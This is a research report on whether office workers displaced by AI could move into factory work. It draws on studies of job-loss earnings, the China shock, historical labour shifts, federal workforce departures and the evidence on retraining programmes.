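Jacobson and colleagues found that even people who got new jobs in the same industry lost about a fifth of their earnings. Knowledge of the industry evidently didn't protect them, so something about the particular employer or job must have been valuable. One possibility is that some firms pay everyone more than other firms do, which explains about half of the losses of people laid off by manufacturers but less than half for displaced workers in general. Another is that people gradually find jobs that suit them unusually well and can't easily replace them. An office administrator who knows every client and every exception in the billing system is worth more to that employer than to any other, including a factory.

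Workers' later earnings also seem to depend heavily on how long they are out of work. Bruce Fallick, John Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) found that workers who spent little or no time without a job after a mass layoff suffered no earnings loss on average, while those who were out of work for a long time still had large losses six years later. If time out of work itself causes the losses, a factory that hires a laid-off clerk at once could spare the clerk years of lower pay, even if the job isn't ideal. But people who find work quickly may be the ones employers most want, in which case hurrying others into jobs would help them much less.

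### Recent job losers

The US government surveys displaced workers every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. In January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again. The share working again was 72.9% for people aged 25 to 54 and 57.3% for those aged 55 to 64.

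The table shows where people stood by the kind of job they had lost.

| Lost job | Working again | Looking for work | Not looking for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% |
| Sales | 77.3% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| Management, business and finance | 65.4% | 20.9% | 13.7% |
| Production | 65.2% | 13.0% | 21.9% |
| Transport and material moving | 65.4% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
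| All occupations | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |

Former office support staff were about as likely as others to be working again, but far more likely to still be looking for work. About 93,000 of them were unemployed while factories had hundreds of thousands of openings. The survey doesn't show whether they had applied for those openings or lived near them. Former production workers were more likely to have given up looking.

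Pay has become worse for those who found work. Among people who had lost a full-time job and were back in one, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. More than a quarter earned at least 20% less. These figures probably understate the losses, because they compare people's pay with what they earned before, not with what they would have earned by now. Jacobson and colleagues found that pay usually starts falling before the layoff, so a survey that covers only the last job uses a baseline that is already too low.

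The published tables list the industry in which workers lost their jobs but not the one they joined, so they can't show how many moved into factories. Manufacturing accounts for about 8% of American employees, but 19% of the long-serving workers displaced from 2023 to 2025 in these tables had lost a manufacturing job. This is partly because factory workers tend to stay with one employer longer, so more of them count as long-serving. Even so, a clerk who takes a factory job to escape layoffs is joining an industry where layoffs are common.

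### The manufacturing decline and the China shock

US manufacturing employment fell from 19.6 million in June 1979 to 11.5 million in December 2009, according to Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption*. It fell in five drops, each tied to a recession, and never fully recovered from any of them. About 5.8 million of the 8.1 million lost jobs disappeared after the start of 2000. The decline could seem to have stopped between recessions, so the small number of AI layoffs in 2026 provides limited reassurance.

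In a 2013 paper, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied one cause of the decline, the growth of imports from China between 1990 and 2007. They compared 722 commuting zones, as Acemoglu and Restrepo later did to study robots. A zone that made furniture or toys faced far more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft. They used China's sales to other rich countries to predict its sales to the United States, so that they would not confuse the effect of imports with changes in what Americans wanted to buy.

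When a zone's imports from China rose by $1,000 per worker over a decade, about six fewer of every 1,000 working-age people there worked in manufacturing, and about two fewer worked in other industries. Two more were unemployed, and between five and six more had stopped looking for work. The zone's working-age population didn't clearly change, so people didn't seem to be leaving for places with more jobs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment over the period.

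Using records for 2000 to 2019, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues found in 2025 that total employment in the affected zones had more than recovered after 2010. The new jobs were mostly in relatively low-paid services such as health care, schools, shops and hospitality. Young people starting their careers and recent immigrants filled most of them, and former factory workers took few. Fewer people moved in or out of the zones than before. Many former factory workers stayed and grew old there, earning less than they had. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lost jobs to imports, reached only a small share of them.

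Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, using confidential census data, give a less gloomy account. They found that in cities with many educated workers, firms that closed production lines often expanded in research, management and wholesaling, sometimes in the same building. Little of this happened in much of the Midwest and the South. In both accounts, a place's recovery depended on what else was growing there. Both also show that total employment can be a misleading measure of a transition, because a town's job count can recover while the people who lost the original jobs do not.

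### When factories did take people in

The major example of factories absorbing workers from elsewhere is the move off the farm. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) puts farming's share of American workers at 41% in 1880. By 1960 it was about 6%, and for most of that period manufacturing was one of the main places where people leaving farms found work.

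Demand for factory goods made this possible. Factories were adding millions of jobs to make things that people were buying for the first time, and they had to attract workers. Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado and Markus Poschke studied twelve industrialised countries and concluded that until about 1920 people left farms mainly because better industrial technology drew them away. Better farm technology became the main cause only after 1960. So most of the people who filled the early factories left farming because the factory offered something better, not because technology had taken their jobs. When demand collapsed in the Depression of the 1930s, some of them went back to the farm.

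Henry Ford wrote in *My Life and Work* (1922) that 43% of the jobs in his company's factories took no more than a day to learn and another 36% took up to a week. Only 1%, in tool and die making, took longer than a year. A farm hand with no experience of machinery could therefore learn most of these jobs within a week.

Pay was the third attraction, and employers sometimes had to raise it sharply. Ford's assembly line was so unpleasant that in 1913 the company had to hire several times as many people as it employed. In January 1914 it roughly doubled the daily pay of workers who qualified, to $5, and people queued at the gates. By contrast, a bookkeeping clerk who became an assembler at the median wage today would take a 10% pay cut.

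Much of the move out of farming also happened between generations. Tommaso Porzio, Federico Rossi and Gabriella Santangelo (2022) estimate that new generations entering the labour market account for nearly half of the worldwide decline in farm employment over the 20th century. Many farmers kept farming, while their children, who had more schooling, took other jobs. This kind of adjustment is slow and doesn't help a 45-year-old whose job disappears this year.

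Factories took in newcomers even faster during the Second World War. American manufacturing employment grew by more than half between 1939 and 1943, as the government ordered huge numbers of ships, aircraft and weapons. Plants split skilled jobs into simple steps so that women, teenagers and farm workers could learn them quickly. When the orders stopped, many of the women lost or left those jobs.

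People who left farming later had a harder time finding factory work. Mechanical cotton pickers spread through the American South in the 1950s and 1960s and displaced many Black farm workers, who joined a migration to northern cities that was already under way. According to the historian Thomas Sugrue, Detroit lost about 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, while its working-age population was growing. The newcomers needed factory work as much as earlier migrants had and were willing to move hundreds of miles for it, but the jobs had started to disappear by the time many of them arrived.

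### The telephone operators

Telephone operators are a closer match for today's office workers, because machines took over a clerical job that employed very many young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when AT&T, then the largest US employer, replaced operators with mechanical switching. AT&T had converted more than half of its network by 1940. Cities switched over at different times, so they could compare young women in cities that had just changed with those in similar cities that hadn't.

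In the cities that switched, most of the jobs for young operators vanished almost at once, but young women who came of age afterwards were no less likely to work. They became typists and secretaries, or went into lower-paid service jobs such as restaurant work. But ten years later, the women who were already operators at the time of the switch were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

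Neither group went mainly into factories, even though manufacturing was then a much larger part of the American economy than it is now. The new generation did well because clerical work was growing quickly in the same cities and needed similar skills. Today AI threatens the modern equivalents of typists and secretaries, along with workers in related jobs. It has also hurt a different group so far, as young people have struggled to get into exposed occupations while older workers have mostly kept their jobs.

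### China's graduates

China offers a recent test of whether a surplus of educated people will fill factories that need workers. Its factories easily absorbed people from the countryside. In 2008, more than a third of the country's roughly 225 million rural migrant workers worked in manufacturing, mostly because factory work paid far better than farming a small plot.

Graduates have been much harder to attract to factory work. In June 2023 China's official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3%, and the government then stopped publishing it for several months. A new measure, which excludes students, was still 18.9% in August 2025. Meanwhile, manufacturers complained of a shortage of skilled workers. State media told graduates to lower their expectations and consider manual jobs. In 2023 a commentary by the state broadcaster invoked Kong Yiji, a poor scholar in a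 1919 story by Lu Xun who is too proud to take off the long gown that marks him as educated. Many young people were furious because they had studied for years expecting that it would spare them factory work.

Many graduates preferred to compete for government posts. About 3.4 million people qualified to sit the national civil service exam in late 2024 for roughly 39,700 jobs, or 86 candidates per job. This suggests that graduates will try for secure office work, even with a very low chance of getting it, before they turn to an assembly line.

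Chinese graduates don't refuse all factory work, though. Chinese media reported in 2021 that a state-owned cigarette maker in Henan province had hired 135 graduates for production jobs, about 30% of them with master's degrees. Jobs with state tobacco companies are secure and comparatively well paid. This is only one employer, but the case is consistent with the other evidence, since the terms of the job seem to have mattered more to the graduates than whether it was in a factory.

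American graduates face different family circumstances, debts and labour laws, so they may choose differently. But China's experience shows that a country can have unemployed graduates and unfilled factory jobs at the same time for years, even with a government more willing than most to tell people where to work.

### Where the federal workers went

Bessent predicted that people leaving the federal government would supply labour for new manufacturing, and their departures are the nearest American test of whether displaced workers take factory jobs. Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026), in *Trauma, Not Dignity*, report that the federal workforce shrank by about 280,000, or 12.1%, between January 2025 and August 2026. Most of those who left resigned or retired, many under a scheme that paid them for several months not to work. Moynihan and colleagues argue that many of them did not really leave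 voluntarily, because the government was also warning of layoffs.

No dataset tracks exactly where departing federal workers went, according to Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (2026). The best partial evidence comes from Revelio Labs, a company that analyses employment records. Its *Trump's Cuts to Federal Workers Are Reshaping Washington* (2025) found that a notable share of those who left in the first half of 2025 had moved to universities, while others went to state and local government or became self-employed, often as consultants. Legal and policy staff were the most likely to leave. The article doesn't mention factories as a destination. However, Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which former officials who now work on assembly lines may not have updated.

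An earlier Revelio Labs analysis of people who left federal jobs after 2022 found manufacturers among their main private employers, including Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. These are federal contractors that hire many engineers, analysts and programme managers. Someone who moves from the Defense Department to a desk job at Lockheed Martin is counted in manufacturing employment but doesn't do production work.

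Public service was the first choice for many former federal workers. Axios reports that more than 12,000 people created a profile on Civic Match, a platform that helps former federal staff find jobs in local government, and that by January 2026 it had helped 182 of them find jobs. The unemployment rate in Washington, D.C. rose from 5% to 6.9% in the year to November 2025. But in late 2025, economists at the Richmond Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank that covers Washington, had found only a modest effect on local economies. They added that it was early and that a fairly strong labour market at the start of the year may have helped.

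The evidence on pay is mixed. Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not 'moved on,' survey shows* (2026) describes a survey of more than 300 people whom the federal government dismissed while they were on probation. Of those in new jobs, 68% earned less than before. 27 UNIHTED, the group that ran the survey, reports in *Intro To The Probationary Project* that 21% of respondents were still unemployed at the end of January 2026, while the news report puts the figure at about 17%. Participation was voluntary, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part. In the government's survey of displaced workers, more than half of the former government employees who were back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before, but that sample is very small and includes people who had worked for states and cities. The same survey found that 25.8% of long-serving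 government workers who lost their jobs had stopped looking for another, against 15.7% of all displaced workers.

In *Some former federal employees are still struggling to find the right fit*, Newhouse (October 2026) reported that workforce officials and lawmakers were still seeing people who couldn't find work to match their skills. People with that complaint are looking for something like their old job and haven't switched to manual work.

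Some thousands of them may still have gone into factories. Manufacturers hire about 3.6 million people a year, so even 50,000 former officials would hardly show in the totals. But manufacturing employment fell through most of 2025, so the new factories that were supposed to need these workers were not yet adding jobs when departures peaked. The test is also more favorable to Bessent than a wave of AI layoffs would be, because only one employer was shrinking and former officials could still look for desk jobs elsewhere. Even so, no source reports a noticeable movement into factories.

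### How fast jobs changed then and now

Deming and colleagues found that the labour market was less turbulent from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period since 1880. They measured turbulence by adding up how much each occupation's share of all jobs changed in each period. Earlier changes, such as the decline of farming, were larger.

The table compares some possible futures using rough calculations of how many percentage points a group's share of American jobs falls each year. Only the official projection includes jobs that AI creates.

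| Change | Share of jobs lost per year |
|---|---|
| Farming, 1880–1960 | 0.4 points |
| Manufacturing, 1979–2009 | 0.4 points |
| Office and administrative support, official projection to 2035 | 0.1 points |
| A quarter of administrative support jobs lost in five years | 0.5 points |
| Half of all white-collar jobs lost in ten years, as Farley predicts | 3 points |

If the official projection is right, office work will shrink far more slowly than farming did. Losing a quarter of administrative jobs in five years would be slightly faster than either of the two great declines, a serious upheaval but close to what has happened before. The decline Farley forecasts would be unprecedented, at about seven times the speed of the move off the farm. That would be too fast to happen mainly through workers retiring and young people choosing other careers.

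Slow change in the national average can hide a great deal of damage. The calmest period in Deming and colleagues' data includes the entire China shock and the loss of almost six million factory jobs. Farming and manufacturing declined at about the same speed, but most people who left farming could move to a growing industry that paid more, while most former factory workers couldn't.

The mix of jobs has been changing faster again since the pandemic. According to Deming and colleagues, the share of Americans working in science, technology and engineering has risen by more than 50% since 2010, while retail sales jobs fell by 25% in a decade. Growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster change will last, and their paper dates from January 2025, before most of the progress in AI agents.

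### Which of the old conditions still hold

Short training is the condition that has changed least. A former receptionist could still learn a simple assembly job nearly as quickly as Ford's recruits did, although skilled jobs now take years to learn.

In 1914 or 1942, factories had far more jobs to fill than people leaving, whereas most factory hires today replace someone who has left. A construction boom tied to AI could change this for a few industries, but manufacturers would have to grow many times faster than they have in 2026 to repeat what happened in either period.

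Pay has changed the most. Factories once drew people because they paid more than the alternatives, but Levinson notes that this premium over other industries has disappeared. Among office workers, mainly the lowest-paid clerks would now gain by moving to factory work. A receptionist who lives near a growing plant could learn a job there in days or weeks and soon earn more than in the old one, much as a farm hand could in 1914.

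The other industries that once took in displaced people have changed as well. Young women who might earlier have become telephone operators could join typing pools, and people in towns that lost factories to China could work in shops, restaurants and hospitals. Typing pools are now gone, shops employ fewer people, and restaurant employment is not growing quickly, though health care employment is. If AI cut clerical jobs everywhere at once, more people might turn to factories than in the past because fewer other employers would be hiring beginners.

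## Does retraining raise the earnings of people who have lost their jobs?

Retraining raises displaced workers' earnings on average, but by so little that the gains take more than a decade to cover the cost of the course. A few programmes raise earnings five or ten times as much, but attempts to copy them have often failed.

### Why trainees are hard to compare with anyone else

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) is the main US federal law that funds job-search help and retraining. According to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025), 70% of the people in its core programmes had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. That figure alone doesn't show whether the programmes helped, because some of those people might have found work anyway. Comparing them with people who didn't sign up could also mislead, since those who sign up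 may be more determined, and government datasets don't record determination.

Adults also tend to enrol in training just after their earnings have fallen. Suppose a bookkeeper has earned $45,000 for years, loses the job in the spring, earns $15,000 that year and starts a course. Two years later the bookkeeper earns $38,000. Comparing earnings before and after the course suggests that it raised them by $23,000 a year. But a colleague who lost the same job and never trained now earns $37,000, so the course added only about $1,000. Comparing the trainee with bookkeepers who kept their jobs would wrongly make the course look harmful. Economists call the fall in earnings before training the "Ashenfelter dip", after Orley Ashenfelter, one of the first to document it.

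A randomized trial avoids both problems. The organisers recruit more suitable applicants than they have places for and draw lots. Both groups then have the same mix of determination and recent bad luck, so any later gap in earnings too large to be chance must come from the offer of a place. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2005 trial of Per Scholas, a 15-week information-technology course in New York. Earnings in both groups dipped sharply in the year people applied, then recovered. Two to five years later, the people who had won a place were earning about $8,700 a year more than those who hadn't.

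Trials have weaknesses too. People who lose the draw can take a course elsewhere, which shrinks the measured difference in earnings. The result is usually an average over everyone offered a place, including those who never turned up, so if only half attended, a gain of $1,000 per offer would mean about $2,000 per person trained. Trials are also expensive, and fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programmes in the United States have been tested in one.

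Chetty and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the effect of training reliably without a lottery. They used tax records covering 327 million American adults to predict what each trainee would have earned without the course, based on the person's past earnings, industry, age, family and neighbourhood. Then they checked the results against 37 randomized trials. Older statistical methods, which used only a year or two of past earnings, were typically off by $4,000 a year or more. The new method was typically off by about $2,100, roughly the same as the trials' own error from chance.

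The new method can pick out a programme that raises pay by $8,000 a year, but it can't tell a useless course from an average one. It also needs people's work histories, so it has not been shown to work for graduates looking for their first job. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in people trusting them. But the trials were a real test, which the older methods failed.

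### What an average course achieves

*An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining* (2026), by independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff, combines 56 randomized US studies. According to Anthropic, each offer of a training place cost about $13,000 and, on average, raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain 2026), an article in Work Shift, gives slightly lower averages from the same review, about two points and $800. The courses took six months on average and prepared mostly young and low-income people for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder. The review left out apprenticeships and community colleges.

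Most of the $1,000 could come from getting a few more people into work. If 2.5 more people in every 100 have a job, and each earns $30,000, average earnings across all 100 rise by $750 even if nobody else earns more.

The gain is also small compared with what displaced workers lose. For a general office clerk on the median wage, the 15% long-term loss typical outside the worst-hit places comes to about $6,750 a year. An average course would make up about a seventh of that.

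The table shows how many years of higher earnings it takes to repay $13,000.

| Gain per year | Years to repay | Years to repay, if later gains count for 3% less each year |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 16 | 23 |
| $1,000 | 13 | 17 |
| $5,000 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| $10,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a gain of $1,000 a year in earnings, training someone older than 52 would not repay its $13,000 cost before the trainee turned 65. The net cost to the government is lower than the table suggests, because the government recovers more than half of its spending through extra taxes and lower benefit payments. According to Anthropic's summary, the programmes roughly break even overall. The trainee usually pays none of the $13,000 but gives up wages during the course.

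Chetty and colleagues found that the earnings gains from retraining usually last. Programmes with large effects after two years still had them 10 to 15 years later, and those with little effect at the start rarely improved.

Anthropic's review of this evidence deserves some suspicion because the company sells the technology that may put people out of work. The review concludes that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale, although a company in that position might want retraining to look effective so that displacement seems manageable. It also calls on governments and other funders to spend more on promising programmes, and taxpayers would pay much of the cost. Anthropic's own model, Claude, extracted the results from the 56 studies.

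Reviews by people with no stake in AI reach similar averages. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (Busso, Cristia and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 40 programmes around the world, excluding those that served only young people. On average, training raised the chance of having a job by 2.6 percentage points and wages by 0.08 of a standard deviation, a unit that allows comparison between rich and poor countries but doesn't translate into dollars. *Employment training* (What Works Growth, 2016), a British evidence review, also found positive but modest effects.

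Effects varied widely between programmes. Busso and colleagues calculated that about 82% of the variation in employment effects was real rather than chance. Technical courses had a detectable effect, but courses that taught only soft skills, such as teamwork, did not. Programmes run by charities and international bodies, which served 339 people on average, raised employment more than government programmes, which served 2,545. This could mean that quality falls as programmes grow, but the small programmes also differed in other ways, including where they operated.

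The economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people, including training, job-search support and subsidised jobs. They found almost no effect on average in the first year after a programme, but clearer gains after two or three years, especially from training. An evaluation that stops early will therefore make training look less effective than it is.

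### The federal trials

The most important trial of a federal programme tested the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which preceded WIOA and worked in much the same way. Evaluators randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could get only basic help, such as job listings, the second could also get one-to-one counselling, and the third could get counselling and money for training. Jacobs reports that counselling improved employment and earnings, but that access to training had no positive effect in the first 30 months.

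The result is weaker evidence against training than it seems. Someone who spent the first year in class had only 18 months left to make up the lost wages. People in the other two groups could also train with money from elsewhere, so the trial measured the effect of adding this particular funding to counselling, not the effect of training compared with no training. Jacobs calls the evidence inconclusive. The finding on counselling is more useful, because counselling is far cheaper than a course and doesn't keep people out of work.

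The WIA trial also came late. The government missed a 2005 deadline for it and awarded the contract only as President George W. Bush was preparing to leave office, according to *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, a critical account from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The previous big trial, of programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act, followed more than 20,000 people at 16 sites from the late 1980s. Jacobs says it found no statistically significant improvement, but the researchers who ran it reported modest gains for adult women. Fain says an evaluation of Job Corps, the federal programme for disadvantaged young people, found essentially no impact.

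Many laid-off workers go to college instead of using these programmes. Between 2004 and 2011, nearly 88,000 unemployed people in Ohio enrolled in public colleges after a layoff, while 27,000 trained through WIA. Leung and Pei (2023) matched Ohio's enrollees with similar unemployed people who didn't enrol. The enrollees earned less for two years, then about 6% more in the third and fourth years. The gains came from people who changed industry, particularly to health care. Some of the 6% may reflect differences between the two groups that the matching missed. But everyone in the study had lost a job, so it is more relevant to displaced workers than most of the American trials.

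### Sector programmes

A sector programme trains people for jobs in one industry, with employers helping to decide what to teach, and then places trainees directly in those jobs. Year Up, the best-studied example, gives disadvantaged young adults five months of full-time classes and a six-month internship. In a trial that began in 2013, it raised earnings by $9,627 a year between the second and fifth years after enrolment. By comparison, a Los Angeles scheme that gave welfare recipients subsidised jobs raised earnings by about $2,000.

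Job placement seems to matter more than what trainees are taught. The training program Year Up teaches much the same curriculum everywhere, but Chetty and colleagues found that it raised earnings more at sites where a larger share of trainees got full-time jobs in the target industry within four months of finishing. The gain averaged $3,040 a year at sites where fewer than 31% did, and $10,163 where at least 80% did. Sites with strong placement may have been in cities with more jobs, so the comparison doesn't prove that better placement would raise earnings everywhere.

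The first job after training doesn't fully explain the higher earnings, though. About 90% of Year Up's trainees had changed jobs within five years, and those who had were still earning $5,762 a year more than predicted. This suggests that training could still help if AI eliminated the job it led to, but other employers in the same fields were still hiring at the time.

Even a good programme's results vary by place and year. People who joined Year Up in 2007 gained about $5,200 a year, those who joined in 2017 gained $12,000, and those who joined in 2022 gained about $9,100. In one city the effect more than tripled over 15 years, while in another it stayed at about $6,800. Official ratings can also be out of date. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* notes that the education department's reports on Year Up and Project QUEST, a San Antonio programme that supports people through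 college courses, can miss studies from the previous year or more.

The successful programmes are hard to copy. Fain reports that building relationships with employers and learning to track local demand for skills can take years. The best programmes also screen applicants intensively. This doesn't bias the trials, because the lottery takes place after the screening, but it limits whom the results apply to. If a programme accepts one applicant in five, its trial doesn't measure what training would do for the other four. An agency under pressure to enrol thousands of laid-off clerks would have to accept a larger share of applicants, and might get smaller gains.

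The Roosevelt Institute (2020), a progressive think tank, makes the general point that trials alone are not enough to tell which programmes will work on a larger scale or in new places. It considers the most promising programmes to be those that give workers a say in how they are run, such as Project QUEST and the Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which helped people who lost jobs to imports, is the closest American precedent for a programme for people displaced by AI, because it served experienced workers hit by a particular economic change. Congress created it in 1962. It paid for workers' training, extended their unemployment benefits while they studied, and helped with moving costs. Equitable Growth, a think tank focused on inequality, recounts the programme's history in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies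 to support displaced workers* (2026). The government approved none of the 26 applications in the first six years, and the programme has taken no new applicants since it lapsed in 2022.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), an evaluation for the Labor Department, compared participants with similar unemployed workers who hadn't taken part. Participants fell behind while they trained and had almost caught up four years later, but they hadn't made up for the lost working time. The estimated net cost to society was $53,802 per participant. Four years may be too short to capture the benefits, and many participants finished their courses during a severe recession. People who enter a long course after a layoff may also have had worse prospects than the workers they were compared with.

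*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) avoids the matching problem by comparing workers whose applications went to different Labor Department investigators. Some investigators approved far more cases than others in the same industry, so similar groups of laid-off workers could get different answers, much as in a lottery. Using 20 years of earnings records, Hyman found that workers who received TAA gave up about $10,000 in income while training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better job markets.

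## Can retraining move people into factory work, and on what scale?

Trade Adjustment Assistance helped people partly by moving them into new industries. An office worker moving into factory work needs the same kind of help, but most people who use Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) services never receive training, and those who do mostly train for other kinds of work. Some small programmes that train people for factory jobs have better results, but they choose their trainees carefully, and in the best trial about half of the applicants had worked in manufacturing before.

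### Two studies of the same records

States send the Labor Department a record for everyone who uses WIOA services, including their earnings before and after and, in some cases, their occupations. Two groups of researchers have used these records to study how workers adapt to new technology, and their findings at first seem to conflict.

In a version published in August 2025, Hyman and colleagues studied how much training raised pay, starting from about 1.6 million courses between 2012 and 2023. They matched trainees with people who had received only job-search help, had left the programme in the same year, and came from the same broad group of occupations with similar AI exposure. Their main exposure score is a 2018 rating of how well machine learning could do an occupation's tasks, so it predates ChatGPT. Caseworkers decide who can train, so luck plays some part in who gets a course. The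 comparison is more believable because the matched groups had similar earnings beforehand, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings.

Trainees from AI-exposed occupations later earned about $1,470 more a quarter, in 2010 dollars, than the workers they were matched with. Those who trained for AI-intensive work gained only about $1,040, or 29% less. But in 25% to 40% of occupations, workers who retrained moved on average to jobs that were both better paid and more exposed to AI. Former paralegals and other legal staff were the most likely to do so.

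The revised version adds data for 2024 and gives a more striking result. Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for workers from AI-exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. (Another version gives $900 and $2,900.) They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to new courses in skills that complement AI. Factory work is one of the less exposed options, so this is the most encouraging evidence in the WIOA records for moving office workers into manual jobs.

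There are good reasons to discount the size of these gains. The August 2025 sample contains only people with earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three after it. It leaves out anyone who finished a course and found no job, so the headline figure can't show whether training helps people find work. Hyman and colleagues say the gains are nearly identical when they relax this rule. But occupations were available for only 22% of the training records, and the final sample has about 108,000 trainees.

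The gains are also suspiciously large. At $1,470 a quarter, or almost $6,000 a year, they are about six times the average in randomized trials. Matching can't account for differences in determination, and the older statistical methods that Chetty and colleagues checked often made large errors. The labour market may explain some of the rest, because the gains were concentrated in the years when employers were most desperate for staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. Karen Ni, one of the four researchers, warned in the Harvard Gazette (2025) against generalising, since most trainees are lower-income displaced workers.

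*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) draws on 23 million records of completed participation in Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) services from 2017 to 2023. About 5% of participants received any training, and the rest got lighter help, such as job matching or careers advice. Among participants whose records had enough detail, 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation.

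To judge whether people ended up better off, Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's move with an index:

score = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

The last two terms measure routine task intensity, which is how much of a job consists of the repetitive, rule-following tasks that earlier machines and software took over. Each term uses a scale from 0 to 1. The scale for pay is roughly logarithmic, so a 10% rise counts about the same for a cleaner as for a manager. A score of 0 means nothing changed, and a positive score means better pay, less routine work or both.

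Suppose a clerk becomes an assembler (all values are invented). Pay rises from 0.60 to 0.64 on the scale, routine mental work falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and routine manual work rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.40 = −0.005. The clerk earns more and is less exposed to AI, but the index rates the move as slightly negative because robots have been taking over work like assembly for decades.

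Most people barely moved on this index, and the median score was 0.01. About 61% of trainees had a positive score, against 58% of people who didn't train. Higher pay accounted for most of the positive scores. The courses may not have caused the higher pay, since trainees had been earning only about half as much as other participants before they enrolled, and pay tends to recover after a bad spell. The people most like laid-off office workers, those in WIOA's stream for dislocated workers, did worse than average, with 49% scoring above zero, compared with 66% in the stream for low-income adults. Older people also did worse, with 47% of those aged 60 to 64 scoring above zero, compared with 65% of those in their early twenties.

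Apprentices were among the most successful. About 71% of people in registered apprenticeships, which are paid jobs with government-approved training, had a positive score, as did 71% of people in courses tailored to a particular employer. When Jacobs and Canedy matched participants with similar people, apprentices scored 0.038 higher than their matches, while trainees as a whole scored 0.009 lower. But the apprentices were younger, with an average age of 28 compared with 37 for other participants, and more of them already had a job when they joined. The comparison also rests on only 1,483 pairs, and the researchers call it suggestive.

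The index relies on the only records that gave an occupation both before and after the programme, about 1% of the total, which Jacobs and Canedy reweighted to resemble the rest. It also leaves out people who finished without finding work, which almost certainly makes WIOA look more successful than it was.

Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from what they compare. Hyman and colleagues compare trainees with similar people who didn't train, and measure the result in dollars. Jacobs and Canedy mostly compare people with their own past, in a group where 95% never took a course. So a course can raise the pay of the few who take it even if the system returns a large share of its users to the work they did before. The papers also define a safe job differently. Moving from an office to a production line usually reduces exposure to AI but can increase exposure to robots, and a worker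 needs protection from both.

Neither paper suggests that WIOA is good at moving people into factory work. Among trainees whose new occupation Jacobs and Canedy could identify, 16% became heavy-truck drivers, by far the largest group, followed by registered nurses, practical nurses and medical assistants. None of the main occupations they list is a production job. Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* cites research by David Deming and colleagues finding that about 40% of trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs. The most common of these, such as nursing assistant, pay less than $25,000 a year.

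### Training aimed at factories

Under the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, the federal government retrained 1.9 million people over about a decade, many of them for factory work. Men typically trained as machine shop workers, car mechanics or welders, and women for clerical jobs, which are now among the most exposed to AI. The program trained about 190,000 people a year when the workforce was less than half its current size, so the equivalent now would be more than 400,000 a year.

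Orley Ashenfelter studied people who started classroom courses under the Act in 1964. Men earned $150 to $500 more a year at first, but the gain fell by about half within five years. Women earned $300 to $600 more, and their gain lasted. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since then, so these were worthwhile gains. But manufacturing employment was growing in the 1960s, and a new machinist could expect to find a job.

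The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, a group of Milwaukee employers and unions, is an example of retraining when factories aren't hiring. It offered courses of two to eight weeks in manufacturing, construction and health care, often at an employer's request. Applicants needed reading or maths skills between sixth- and tenth-grade level, roughly those of a 12- to 16-year-old. *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (Maguire, Freely and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomized trial, begun in 2003, in which people given a place earned $6,255 more over two years than those who weren't. This result helped give sector programmes a good reputation.

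The manufacturing trainees, however, earned no more than the control group. Construction trainees gained the most, followed by those in health care. Local factories were in a downturn, and the partnership suspended its manufacturing courses during the study. The trial had only 341 people across all three tracks, too few to measure the factory course's effect precisely. Still, the programme's unusually close ties to manufacturers could not make up for the shortage of factory jobs.

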